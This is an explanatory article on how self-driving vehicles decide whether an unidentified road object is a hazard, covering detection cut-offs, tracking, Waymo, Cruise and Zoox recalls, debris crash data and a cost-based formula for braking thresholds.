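# Risk thresholds for unidentified road objects in self-driving vehicles

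## How a self-driving vehicle comes to treat an object as a hazard

A self-driving vehicle runs on an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all of the driving within set conditions. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses the term for Levels 3 to 5 of the industry's scale of automation. Level 2 systems also steer and control speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged.

Most objects a self-driving vehicle meets on the road belong to a class its software recognizes, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. An unidentified object is one that the sensors detect but the software cannot classify, and the vehicle must still carry on, slow down, steer away or stop. The hazard threshold is the level of estimated risk above which the vehicle changes its driving because of an object. If the threshold is too high, the vehicle will eventually hit something it should have avoided,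 but if it is too low, the vehicle will brake for shadows, and braking hard can cause a crash behind it.

In a hypothetical case, a driverless delivery van is travelling at 50 mph, about 22 metres per second, when its sensors detect a dark shape in its path 90 metres ahead. The shape may be a shadow, a flattened box, a tyre or a person lying down. If the van holds its speed, it will reach it in about four seconds.

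### From the sensors to the brakes

For two decades most developers built self-driving software as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives the usual order as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, with a map and a positioning system alongside.

The van's three types of sensor measure the shape in different ways. A camera records light and colour, so a shadow and a tyre can both appear as dark patches. Lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. A shadow adds no height to that cloud, and a flattened box adds hardly any. Radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes, and a tyre or a body returns a much weaker echo than a car.

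Perception turns these signals into a list of objects. A detector identifies patches of road that may be occupied and gives each a confidence score, and a classifier (often the same neural network) adds a label. Few companies publish the details, so the clearest example is Autoware, an open-source driving system with public documentation. One of its lidar detectors, *lidar transfusion*, covers about 92 metres in each direction and has five classes: car, truck, bus, bicycle and pedestrian. If the van relied on that detector alone, the shape would have come into range only a tenth of a second ago, and three of the four things it might be would have no label. The person would have one, but a detector trained mostly on people who stand and walk may give a low score to someone lying flat.

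Next, a tracker links detections over time into a tracking history, a record of the object's past positions. The software estimates speed and direction from this history, and the prediction module uses these estimates to forecast where the object will be over the next few seconds. The forecast also depends on the object's label, since a bicycle is expected to move differently from a parked car. That label can change repeatedly, as it did before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, when the software alternated between vehicle, bike and unknown object for about five seconds, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

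The planner then chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and the control software converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. The planner can choose badly even when perception is accurate. When *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of the objects in camera view, one completed 89.7% of the simulated driving events without having an at-fault collision, breaking a rule, stalling or leaving the road, and the other completed 56.8%.

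### Four settings in a row

In a modular system, what people call "the threshold" is at least four settings, often in different modules and quite possibly set by different teams. An object must pass all of them to affect the driving.

The detection confidence setting applies first. A detector produces many weak candidates, and the software discards those that score below a cut-off. The default cut-off is 0.4 in *lidar centerpoint*, another of Autoware's detectors. *Beyond the Benchmark* also uses a fixed cut-off for each detector and each class in its experiments. At a cut-off of 0.4, if the dark shape scores 0.35, the software does not pass it to the planner, even though the sensors registered it and the detector proposed it.

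A system need not discard detections with low scores. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) treats detections above its cut-off as reliable and screens those below it further as possible unknown objects. That seems to suit the van's problem better, since strange objects tend to score low. Somebody still has to choose a cut-off that lets the screen catch unknown objects without flooding the system with false alarms. The system uses the resulting flag to judge whether resolving the uncertainty would be likely to improve the driving decision, so the flag does not directly change the plan.

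The confidence score can also fall below the cut-off while the vehicle still needs to respond to the object. In a real-vehicle test with a cut-off of 0.75, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) recorded an abrupt loss of confidence in a stop sign when the car was already within the critical range. According to the paper, such a drop could make a vehicle abandon a braking manoeuvre it had already begun.

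Partly for that reason, trackers require repeated observations, and the confirmation setting is the number required. According to the September 2025 documentation of Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, a track of any class, including unknown, needs three measurements before it counts as confident, and by default the tracker does not publish tentative tracks. If measurements arrive ten times a second, the third comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and the van has covered about 4.5 metres. This delay is short, but it grows when detections are intermittent, as they may well be for a low, dark object at long range.

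Some trackers take longer to confirm unidentified objects than identified ones. In MathWorks' *trackerjpda system object*, a component of a commercial engineering toolkit, a detection with a known class confirms its track immediately, while a track without a class needs more detections. This is sensible because a label is evidence that the object is real, but it also means that unidentified objects reach the planner later.

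Other rules in the perception software can also remove an object. By February 2026, the documentation of Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* no longer listed the three-measurement count. It included a new setting that merges unknown objects into a nearby object moving above a certain speed, to avoid false detections. The guidance is to keep unknown objects near a stationary object. An Autoware user reported an apparently unintended removal in the bug report *obstacle pointcloud based validator node Incorrectly removes the small DetectedObjects*. The detector occasionally found traffic cones, but a later validation step deleted them.

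The next factor is estimated harm, or how bad it would be to hit the object. The software needs some way to rank objects by this harm, because a vehicle that stopped for leaves or plastic bags would be impractical. The best public evidence of such a setting is Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which the robotaxi company filed with NHTSA after one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. The recall covered 672 vehicles, and Waymo listed the perception system's "low damage score" for the pole as one of the conditions for such a collision.

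Waymo does not define the score in the filing, but the name suggests an estimate of the damage a collision would do. If so, the software had detected the pole and rated it as not worth avoiding. The low score was not enough by itself. The map also had to lack a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the pole had to stand in the car's intended path, and there had to be no other object nearby that the car would have avoided anyway. The van's software has to assign a value before it can tell the four candidates apart, even though they belong at opposite ends of any such scale.

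The last setting is the risk at which the planner acts. Autoware's stopping module uses rules about type and geometry instead of multiplying a probability by the severity of the outcome. An object counts as a reason to stop if its type is on a list, it lies close enough to the planned path (with a separate margin for unknown objects), and it will not cross and clear the path in time. Another Autoware planner has a yes/no switch for whether the vehicle should regulate its speed at all for unknown objects in its path. Setting that switch involves a judgement about risk, even though the setting contains no risk figure.

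The stopping module also limits braking. It calculates how hard the vehicle would have to brake to stop in time and cancels the planned stop if that exceeds the limit, because Autoware did not design the module for emergency braking. If the van brakes steadily from 90 metres, it needs about 2.8 metres per second squared to stop short of the shape. From 45 metres it needs twice that, about 5.6. A system that waits for better evidence can therefore wait until this module will no longer stop the vehicle, and another part of the software has to take over. To reduce hesitation, the planner also keeps the closest obstacle for a set time after it drops off the perception list, in case the detector has lost it only for a moment.

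Because the four settings apply in sequence, their misses add up. If each setting lets through 95 of every 100 real hazards that reach it, and the failures are independent, the vehicle brakes for only about 81 of the original 100. Real failures are not independent, since an object that is hard to detect is usually hard to track as well, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A team that checks only its own setting's 95% will not see the combined loss.

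### Two kinds of mistake

A false positive occurs when a vehicle treats something harmless, or nothing at all, as a hazard. For example, the van might brake when the shape is a shadow. Such braking is called false braking, though drivers usually call it phantom braking. A false negative occurs when a vehicle fails to treat a real hazard as one, for example if the shape is a person and the van drives on.

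Papers on detectors use "false positive" and "false negative" more narrowly. *CODEI* (2025), on the joint design of perception and decision-making, defines the false positive rate as the probability of a detection when no object is present, and the false negative rate as the probability of missing an object that is present. By these definitions, a detector that reports the flattened box has made no error, because the box exists, but a van that brakes hard for it has still committed a false positive in the sense that matters on the road. A detector's published error rates therefore do not directly measure the vehicle's.

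For any given detector, raising the confidence cut-off removes false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. The chosen setting, which fixes both rates, is called the operating point. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) shows how far from perfect a realistic operating point can be. With a cut-off of 0.25, a detection mode that used little computing kept 5.4 of about 18.5 recorded objects inside the camera image and added 0.83 false ones. With the same cut-off, a mode that used more computing kept more real objects (7.7) but also added more false ones (1.68). Some of the missed objects were presumably distant or hidden behind others, so these figures do not mean that a car would hit most of what is in front of it.

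An operating point chosen in one set of conditions may not work as well in another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses work by Oksuz and colleagues, who tuned a detector's cut-offs on one collection of road images and tested it on another. At the selected operating point, most of its errors were misses. False positives can also rise in unfamiliar conditions. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested a trigger that fires when a running estimate of conflict with other road users passes 0.55. It fired falsely nine times in just under six minutes of routine city driving. On eight minutes of highway recordings from a different source, it fired 203 times, in part because its lane-finding software relied on a yellow centre line that those roads did not have.

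This is one reason developers and regulators restrict where a system may drive. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. Draft United Nations rules would have manufacturers describe its geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026. Restricting the domain can keep a vehicle off icy roads, but loose tyres can still end up on the roads it is allowed to use.

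### Systems that learn the whole task

Many newer systems are end-to-end and have no such settings to inspect. An end-to-end system is a neural network, or several networks trained together, that maps sensor data to driving actions with few explicit stages in between. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the commercial shift to these systems came in 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that some research systems go directly from image to action. Others also learn to detect objects as a side task.

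A network that outputs brake commands has a hazard threshold even if nobody wrote one down, because it will brake for some dark shapes and not for others. This threshold comes from training, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe as having two phases. The network first learns to copy competent human drivers, and then reinforcement learning adjusts it with rewards for safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions. A developer who increases the reward for smooth driving may well make the vehicle less willing to brake for a doubtful shape, without having considered that case. The human examples also have a gap, since few recorded drives include a person lying in the road.

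An engineer can open Autoware's configuration, read the setting of 0.4 and question it. If the vehicle uses a single network instead, the engineer has to present the vehicle with many shapes at many distances and infer the boundary from how it responds. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) makes the broader point that modular systems are easier to interpret but pass early errors on to later stages.

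The two designs are more alike than their marketing suggests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that the newer systems still have structure, and that they are end-to-end because their learned parts are trained around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's current system combines the two designs. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects from camera, lidar and radar, followed by a separate layer on the vehicle that checks each proposed path. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a rival design to sell, so his view is not neutral. Still, a separate checking layer does let engineers set an explicit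 limit, and somebody then has to decide how cautious that limit should be.

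## Estimating what each mistake would cost

How cautious the threshold should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the van drives on at 50 mph and the dark shape is a person, the collision will probably kill them. If the van brakes hard and the shape is a shadow, it usually loses a few seconds and some parcels shift, but occasionally a vehicle behind will run into it. A formula can weigh these consequences against the odds, but its result depends on estimates of their severity, and the evidence for those estimates is patchy.

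### What makes a collision harmful

Speed matters most, because a vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. The van has four times as much energy at 50 mph as at 25 mph. Braking therefore makes a collision less severe even when it starts too late to prevent one. At 50 mph, braking at 2.8 metres per second squared would stop the van in 90 metres. If the van starts braking only 45 metres from the shape, it loses half its energy before the collision but still hits the shape at about 35 mph.

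The object's mass also matters. If a vehicle of mass M, travelling at speed v, hits a loose object of mass m and pushes it along, the vehicle's speed drops by

v × m / (M + m).

Hitting a tyre with a hundredth of the van's mass would slow the van by about 0.2 metres per second, which a passenger would barely feel. Hitting an object as heavy as the van would halve the van's speed almost at once, a loss of 11 metres per second. A utility pole may weigh less than the van, but the ground holds it in place, so the van could lose all 22 metres per second in the time its front end takes to crumple. Software that considered only the pole's weight would badly underestimate the harm.

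Rigidity affects where the energy of a collision goes. A mattress gives way when hit, while a block of concrete of the same weight can burst a tyre or break the steering. The formula leaves out this kind of harm. A loose tyre that hardly slows the van could still jam under a wheel and send the van off the road, or fly up into the windscreen of the car behind.

The formula is most misleading when the object is a person. A person weighs far less than a van, so the van would lose little speed and might only have a dented bumper. A score that measured only damage to the vehicle would therefore rank hitting a person as much less serious than hitting a pole. The estimate has to include harm to people outside the vehicle, including those the sensors cannot see, since someone could be inside or behind a large upright box or a heap of tarpaulin. When the software cannot identify the object, even a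 small chance that it is a person can account for most of the expected harm.

A collision with a person can cause severe harm even at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a defect reported by Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. A Zoox vehicle that was stationary, or moving at less than half a metre per second, could lose track of someone lying right beside it and then pull away. Even at walking pace, a vehicle can crush a person on the ground, so an estimate based on speed alone would put the harm far too low. Zoox argued that the risk does not arise at higher speeds, partly because the vehicle is then highly unlikely to lose track of the person. If a collision put the person there, a separate system detects the impact and alerts remote staff.

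### Debris on American roads

Two of the things the dark shape might be, the tyre and the flattened box, are ordinary road debris. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by the American Automobile Association, published national figures on debris crashes in *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025). It estimates that debris played a part in about 320,000 police-reported crashes in the United States from 2018 to 2023. These crashes injured about 32,800 people and killed 433, an average of 72 deaths a year (95% confidence interval 55 to 89).

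| How the crash happened | Crashes | Injuries | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object fell from a vehicle, or a vehicle set it in motion, and it hit or was hit by another | 139,701 | 13,419 | 101 | 0.7 |
| A vehicle hit an object lying in the road | 145,436 | 11,114 | 122 | 0.8 |
| A vehicle avoided an object and then crashed | 34,586 | 8,269 | 210 | 6.1 |

Crashes that followed an attempt to avoid debris made up 11% of the total but caused about half of the deaths. The driver had swerved in most of these crashes. They were roughly seven times as deadly per crash as those in which a vehicle drove into an object lying in the road. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety concludes that hitting debris may sometimes be less dangerous than a sudden manoeuvre to avoid it.

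Police reports leave out successful swerves and harmless impacts, such as running over a cardboard box, so they don't show that swerving is seven times as dangerous as hitting the object. Drivers may also swerve more often when they are going fast or the object is large, and in those cases hitting it would have been worse than average too. A proper comparison of the two choices would have to include the successful swerves.

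Still, the figures are a good reason to give braking and steering separate costs in the planner. If the van brakes in its own lane, the main danger is being hit from behind. If it steers into the next lane, it can hit an oncoming car or leave the road, and either could kill someone even if the object was only a box. However, an automated vehicle has an advantage over the drivers in these statistics because it can check the next lane before it moves.

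The estimate of deaths is also less certain than the table suggests. No national database records whether a crash involved debris, so the researchers read 901 Michigan police reports, sampled from 24,375 that looked relevant. They worked out what percentage of the crashes had really involved debris and applied the percentages, which varied with severity, to national crash counts. Debris was involved in 74% of the sampled crashes without injuries, but in only 28% of those that killed or seriously injured someone.

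For deaths after avoiding an object, the researchers had reports on only seven fatal crashes, and they confirmed debris in five. They found no significant difference overall between fatal and serious-injury crashes, so they pooled the two groups, which lowered the share with confirmed debris to 28% for this type of crash. Applying 28% to 744 deaths nationally gives the 210 in the table, while applying five out of seven would give about 530. Seven reports are far too few to support the higher figure, but they suggest that avoidance could account for well over half of debris deaths.

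The researchers counted dead animals as debris but left out live animals and people. Their statistics therefore help estimate the harm from hitting the tyre or the box, but not from hitting a person lying down. A developer who used the average harm of a debris crash for any unidentified object would leave out the worst possibility, that the object is a person.

Tyres were the most common item in the Michigan sample, appearing in 68 crashes. Reviewers also found sofas, ladders, kayaks and a chicken coop. Police listed the debris as unknown in 74 of the 426 confirmed debris reports, or about a fifth of crashes after weighting. Software that gives each class of object a typical severity also needs a value for objects that remain unidentified even after a crash.

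### Three Waymo recalls

Three of Waymo's recall filings show what can happen when the software underestimates the harm from hitting something, or detects an object and responds too weakly. In a recall filing, a manufacturer describes a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. The three recalls covered 672, 1,212 and then 3,791 vehicles. The increase mostly reflects the growth of the fleet, since each recall covered every driverless-capable car running the affected software.

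The utility pole recall, 24E-049, is the only one of these recalls in which Waymo names a value that looks like an estimate of severity, the damage score. The pole's low score mattered only because the map also lacked a hard road edge, the pole was in the car's path, and there was nothing else nearby to avoid. If the car had been steering around a bin next to the pole, it would probably have missed both, and the low score might have gone unnoticed. A bad severity estimate can go undetected for many trips when another part of the system keeps the car away from the object. The recall covered systems produced from March 2022 onwards, and the pole crash happened on 21 May 2024.

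Waymo did not report why the score was low, and the cause can't be determined from its public filing. The software may have classified the pole as something flimsy. It may also have predicted little damage because the car was moving slowly. That prediction would not have been entirely wrong, since the car was empty and the collision left it with some damage. It would be worrying if the score ignored speed, because a pole at 50 mph would then get the same low score.

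To fix the problem, Waymo updated its software by 3 June and had every affected car on a new map by 6 June. Adding a hard edge to the map keeps cars away from a pole even if the damage score is still too low. This is a sensible precaution for permanent objects, but it doesn't help with new debris, such as a tyre that has just fallen off a lorry.

The second recall, 25E-034, concerned chains, gates and similar barriers. Like a pole fixed in the ground, a chain can be held in place by its posts, so its weight is a poor guide to the harm a collision would do. Eight days before the pole crash, NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo that covered collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. The agency cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then reported nine more with similar barriers, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 collisions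 injured anyone.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how the object was detected or how the system responded to the detection. That covers nearly everything that could go wrong. The car needs better perception if it failed to detect a chain, and a better estimate of harm if it detected the chain but treated it as harmless. Waymo does not say how many of the 16 collisions belong to each group, so counting them all as failures of severity estimation would be wrong.

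The absence of injuries is weak evidence that such collisions are generally minor. The filing doesn't include speeds, and many gates are at the entrances to car parks and private roads, where cars move slowly. A chain that scratches a bumper at 5 mph could do much more damage at 30 mph.

Waymo said that when NHTSA began its examination, it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement and was working on software updates. According to the company, a new version reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024 and "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but it gives no figure. Waymo filed the recall the following May. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing both recalls (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). The agency had earlier said that several of the incidents involved clearly visible objects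 that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. However, a person can see a chain that returns only a handful of lidar points, so these objects may still have been hard for the car to detect.

In the incident behind the flood recall, 26E-026, an unoccupied Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit reached a flooded section that it could not safely cross on 20 April 2026. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected potentially untraversable water but continued at reduced speed. Floodwater swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. Nobody was hurt.

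Waymo left the cause field of the filing blank. Its statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) refers to an area of improvement on flooded, higher-speed roads but does not explain the cause. The car may have misjudged the depth, the harm or something else, and the filing contains no evidence for one of these over the others.

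The incident shows why a developer should estimate harm separately for each possible response. Slowing down reliably helps when the hazard is a solid object, because the energy of the impact falls with the square of the speed, but arriving at half the speed may hardly help when the hazard is water deep enough to carry a car away. A planner that assumes slowing down reduces the harm from every hazard will overrate it in cases like deep water. A person lying in the road is an intermediate case, since an impact at 25 mph would be less violent than one at 50 mph but could still kill them.

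As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it began using weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The final remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Keeping cars away from places that may flood reduces the number of floods the software has to judge, but leaves those places without robotaxis in heavy rain.

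### Braking for nothing

False braking does little harm on an empty road. In traffic, the harm depends largely on how hard the vehicle brakes and how closely the next one follows. Suppose a driver is following the van at the same 22 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the van brakes at 2.8 metres per second squared, the driver needs a gap of only about 5 metres to avoid hitting it. If the van brakes to a stop at 7, the driver needs about 33 metres, and many drivers follow more closely than that.

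Braking gently for a shadow 90 metres away would rarely hurt anyone. Braking hard for the same shadow, after the software has spent two seconds classifying it, is more likely to injure someone. The harm from a false positive depends on when the vehicle acts, so a developer cannot sensibly represent it with one fixed number.

The field evidence closest to the van's shadow comes from Teslas, although these were Level 2 cars with drivers. From February 2022 until June 2026, NHTSA investigated complaints of phantom braking in about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts 25,900 incidents and no crashes or injuries. Typically, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead. Many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road.

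So many incidents without a crash are fairly good evidence that this kind of braking is seldom dangerous. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, not far above the gentle braking in the example. NHTSA also found that the slowing did not shorten the gap to the following vehicle enough to cause a collision.

A driverless van may not be as safe. The Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and their cars did not come to a complete stop. The van has no driver to do this, so if its software keeps classifying the shadow as a hazard, the van may stop completely in a lane where other traffic is moving at 50.

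The count also depends on what people chose to report. NHTSA noted that complaints rose around events such as a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and related news coverage. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Better software probably explains some of this fall, but drivers may also have got used to the braking or stopped reporting it.

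NHTSA closed the case without any action by Tesla, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. The agency added that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety defect.

The robotaxi investigations involved harder braking, and people were hurt. NHTSA investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, from December 2022 to August 2024. It analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes (*Automated Driving System (ADS)*, 2024). Four of the ten injured a vulnerable road user, meaning someone with no vehicle body around them, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

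NHTSA selected the 7,632 events by measures such as the rate of deceleration, without assessing whether the braking was appropriate. The total would therefore include justified braking, such as a hard stop for a child running into the road. NHTSA does not say what share of the events was unnecessary.

Cruise recalled the software on its 1,194 vehicles in August 2024. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) describes unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. The software could mispredict the follower's path, the sensors could become less precise when the follower came too close, or the software could respond wrongly to a supposed risk ahead that had nothing to do with the follower. Only the last case resembles braking for a dark shape, and Cruise does not say how often it occurred.

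Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall to resolve the investigation. It identified eight collisions that might be related, while NHTSA had counted ten. It also said it had shown NHTSA that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. If the data support this claim, the vehicles might still make the road safer overall. But the recall report does not include the data, and a low rate of false braking would not show that the remaining cases were harmless.

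NHTSA began investigating Zoox after two collisions within a week in April 2024. Zoox's recall chronology describes both. In Las Vegas, a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it as a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test vehicle and crossed from one side of the lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. NHTSA reported that both motorcyclists hit the Zoox vehicle and suffered minor injuries, and that both crashes happened in daylight and within the system's operational design domain.

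NHTSA closed its investigation in March 2025, having found that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox updated the software before issuing a recall that covered 258 vehicles. It told NHTSA that neither of the two issues was a defect, because the situations were unlikely to arise and the harm was low. NHTSA and Zoox disagree about how much harm is acceptable and how often, but neither published a figure for either.

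NHTSA linked Cruise and Zoox vehicles to 14 collisions, half of which injured someone. The debris estimates come to about 76 injuries per 1,000 crashes in which a vehicle hit an object lying in the road. The comparison is not fair, because NHTSA was looking for harmful braking, while the debris figures include every minor bump the police recorded. Still, it suggests that developers should not treat false braking as harmless, since a motorcyclist behind the van is nearly as exposed as a person lying in front of it.

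But the robotaxi cases are weak evidence about unidentified objects in particular. In the two collisions that Zoox describes, the software was reacting to a real cyclist and a real motorcyclist, and it either mispredicted what they would do or braked too hard for them. These cases show what can happen when a driverless vehicle brakes hard without good reason, but not how often a shadow or an empty box would make it do so.

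A developer would most like to know the chance that a false brake leads to a crash, but neither the investigations nor track tests for false braking provide it. The Cruise figures allow a rough calculation. If all ten crashes followed unnecessary braking, and all 7,632 hard-braking events were unnecessary, about one false hard brake in 760 led to a crash. If only a tenth of the events were unnecessary, the rate would be about one in 76. Either rate would be lower if some of the ten crashes followed justified braking. With this much uncertainty, a developer should try a wide range of values and check whether the choice of threshold changes.

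The Cruise investigation also covered vehicles that stopped and stayed in place. NHTSA found that the risk depended heavily on where the vehicle was and on whether its hazard lights made it easy to notice. None of the cases it reviewed led to a crash or an injury. A stopped van on a 50 mph road is probably more dangerous than a stopped robotaxi on a city street, so a developer should hesitate to treat a complete stop as without risk.

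### Uber's crashes before Tempe

People sometimes cite the crash record of Uber's test fleet as further evidence of the harm false braking causes. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, prepared after the fatal crash in Tempe, lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which Uber's cars were driving themselves. Other vehicles struck the Uber car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind and eight times in a sideswipe.

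The NTSB does not report whether the Uber cars had braked before the 25 rear-end strikes, out of 37, so these collisions don't establish that the fleet brakes when it shouldn't. Some of the cars may have been waiting at a red light, and others may have slowed for a real hazard while the driver behind was looking at a phone. The report also gives no mileage for the period and no comparison with human-driven cars on the same streets, so there is no way to tell whether 25 is a high number.

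The Uber cars hit something in only two incidents. In one, a car hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that was sticking out into its lane. A severity estimate could easily underrate such an object, though the NTSB does not say whether the software had detected it. In the other, the human operator took over, steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. That collision somewhat resembles the debris crashes in which the driver swerved. In the last two incidents, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped Uber car.

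Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software held back emergency braking for one second, a delay the company said it had introduced because of false alarms. Uber later removed the delay and told the NTSB that hard braking for falsely detected emergencies had not increased. Its evidence came from a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at speeds of up to 25 mph, with software that it had also changed in several other ways. At 25 mph, the driver in the earlier example would need a gap of only about 17 metres behind a hard-braking van, about half the gap needed at 50 mph.

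## Turning the costs into a threshold

A planner can weight the cost of each mistake by its probability. Let p be the probability that an object is dangerous and 1 − p the probability that it is harmless. Let C be the cost of stopping for a harmless object, including the delay and the risk of a rear-end crash. Let H be the net harm avoided by stopping for a dangerous object, which is the harm of driving on minus any harm and cost that remain if the vehicle stops.

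Suppose a vehicle meets many objects with the same p. If it stops for all of them, it wastes C on a share 1 − p of them and saves H on a share p. Stopping is the cheaper policy when

pH > (1 − p)C.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(C + H) > C, so the vehicle should stop when

p > C / (C + H).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a needless stop were as bad as a collision, the threshold would be 50%. Braking only for objects that are more likely than not to be dangerous therefore amounts to weighting the two mistakes equally. When H is far larger than C, the threshold is very close to C/H.

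### The van's threshold

Suppose that a needless stop costs $2 and that stopping for a dangerous object avoids $200,000 of harm on average. Both figures are invented. The van's threshold is then 2 / 200,002, or about 1 in 100,000.

The $200,000 can be an average over very different objects. If one dangerous object in 50 were a person, the developer valued preventing that person's death at $10 million, and the other objects added little to the average, H would be about $200,000.

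With a threshold this low, nearly all the van's stops for doubtful shapes could be needless. Among shapes right at the threshold, it would stop about 100,000 times, at a total cost of $200,000, to avoid one $200,000 harm. That would be a strange way to drive, and it results partly from giving the van only two options.

Suppose the van can also slow down, which costs $0.20 if the shape is harmless and avoids 60% of the harm, or $120,000, if it is dangerous. Slowing is better than carrying on when p × 120,000 exceeds (1 − p) × 0.20, which happens when p is above about 1.7 in a million. Stopping costs $1.80 more than slowing if the shape is harmless and avoids a further $80,000 of harm if it is dangerous, so it is better than slowing only when p is above about 22 in a million.

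| Probability that the shape is dangerous | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7 in a million | Carry on |
| 1.7 to 22 in a million | Slow down |
| Above 22 in a million | Stop |

With slowing as a middle option, the van responds to more shapes but stops for fewer. At the old threshold of 10 in a million, carrying on and stopping each have an expected cost of about $2, while slowing costs about $1, made up of 20 cents of delay and 80 cents of remaining risk.

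Slowing is worthwhile here because it avoids 60% of the harm for 10% of the cost of a stop. If it avoided less than 10% of the harm, as may be the case with deep floodwater, it would never be the response with the lowest expected cost. For an unidentified object, the planner has to average the benefit of slowing over everything the object might be.

### How much the estimates matter

If either cost is off by some factor, the threshold is off by nearly the same factor. The table gives approximate thresholds for choosing between stopping and carrying on, again with invented costs.

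| Cost of a needless stop | H = $20,000 | H = $200,000 | H = $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| $20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| $200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

All of these values of C are plausible. The rough calculation from the Cruise investigation gave one crash for every 76 to 760 false hard brakes. If a rear-end crash cost $15,000, that risk alone would add about $20 to $200 to the cost of a needless hard stop. It would add almost nothing to the cost of a gentle stop with nobody behind, so the planner should recalculate C as traffic changes.

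H depends on whose harm the planner counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle, then proposes a planner that can switch to the perspective of any other road user. In the dark shape example, if the planner counted only repairs to the van, hitting a person might count as $2,000 of harm, and the threshold would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

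Setting H too low can cost more per object than setting it too high. Suppose the true value is $200,000 and a stop costs $2. If the software uses $20,000, the van drives on at probabilities up to 1 in 10,000, where the expected harm is $20, so the mistake costs up to $18. If the software uses $2 million, the van stops at probabilities down to 1 in a million, where the expected harm is 20 cents, so the mistake costs up to $1.80.

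This is a good reason to choose the higher figure when H is uncertain. But roads have many more nearly harmless shapes than doubtful ones, so a fleet could make the $1.80 mistake thousands of times for every $18 mistake. A developer needs to know how often each probability occurs before deciding which mistake costs more in total.

### Graded responses in patents

Inventors have also proposed varying the response to unknown objects, because a uniform response can be excessive and disrupt traffic. In *Control Subsystem and Method to Define the Response of an Autonomous Vehicle*, a European patent held by the self-driving truck company TuSimple, Shi, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe a vehicle that measures an unknown object's height and width and sorts it by height. The vehicle can straddle a small object. Depending on the size and position of other objects, it can change lanes, slow down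 while moving to one side, or stop.

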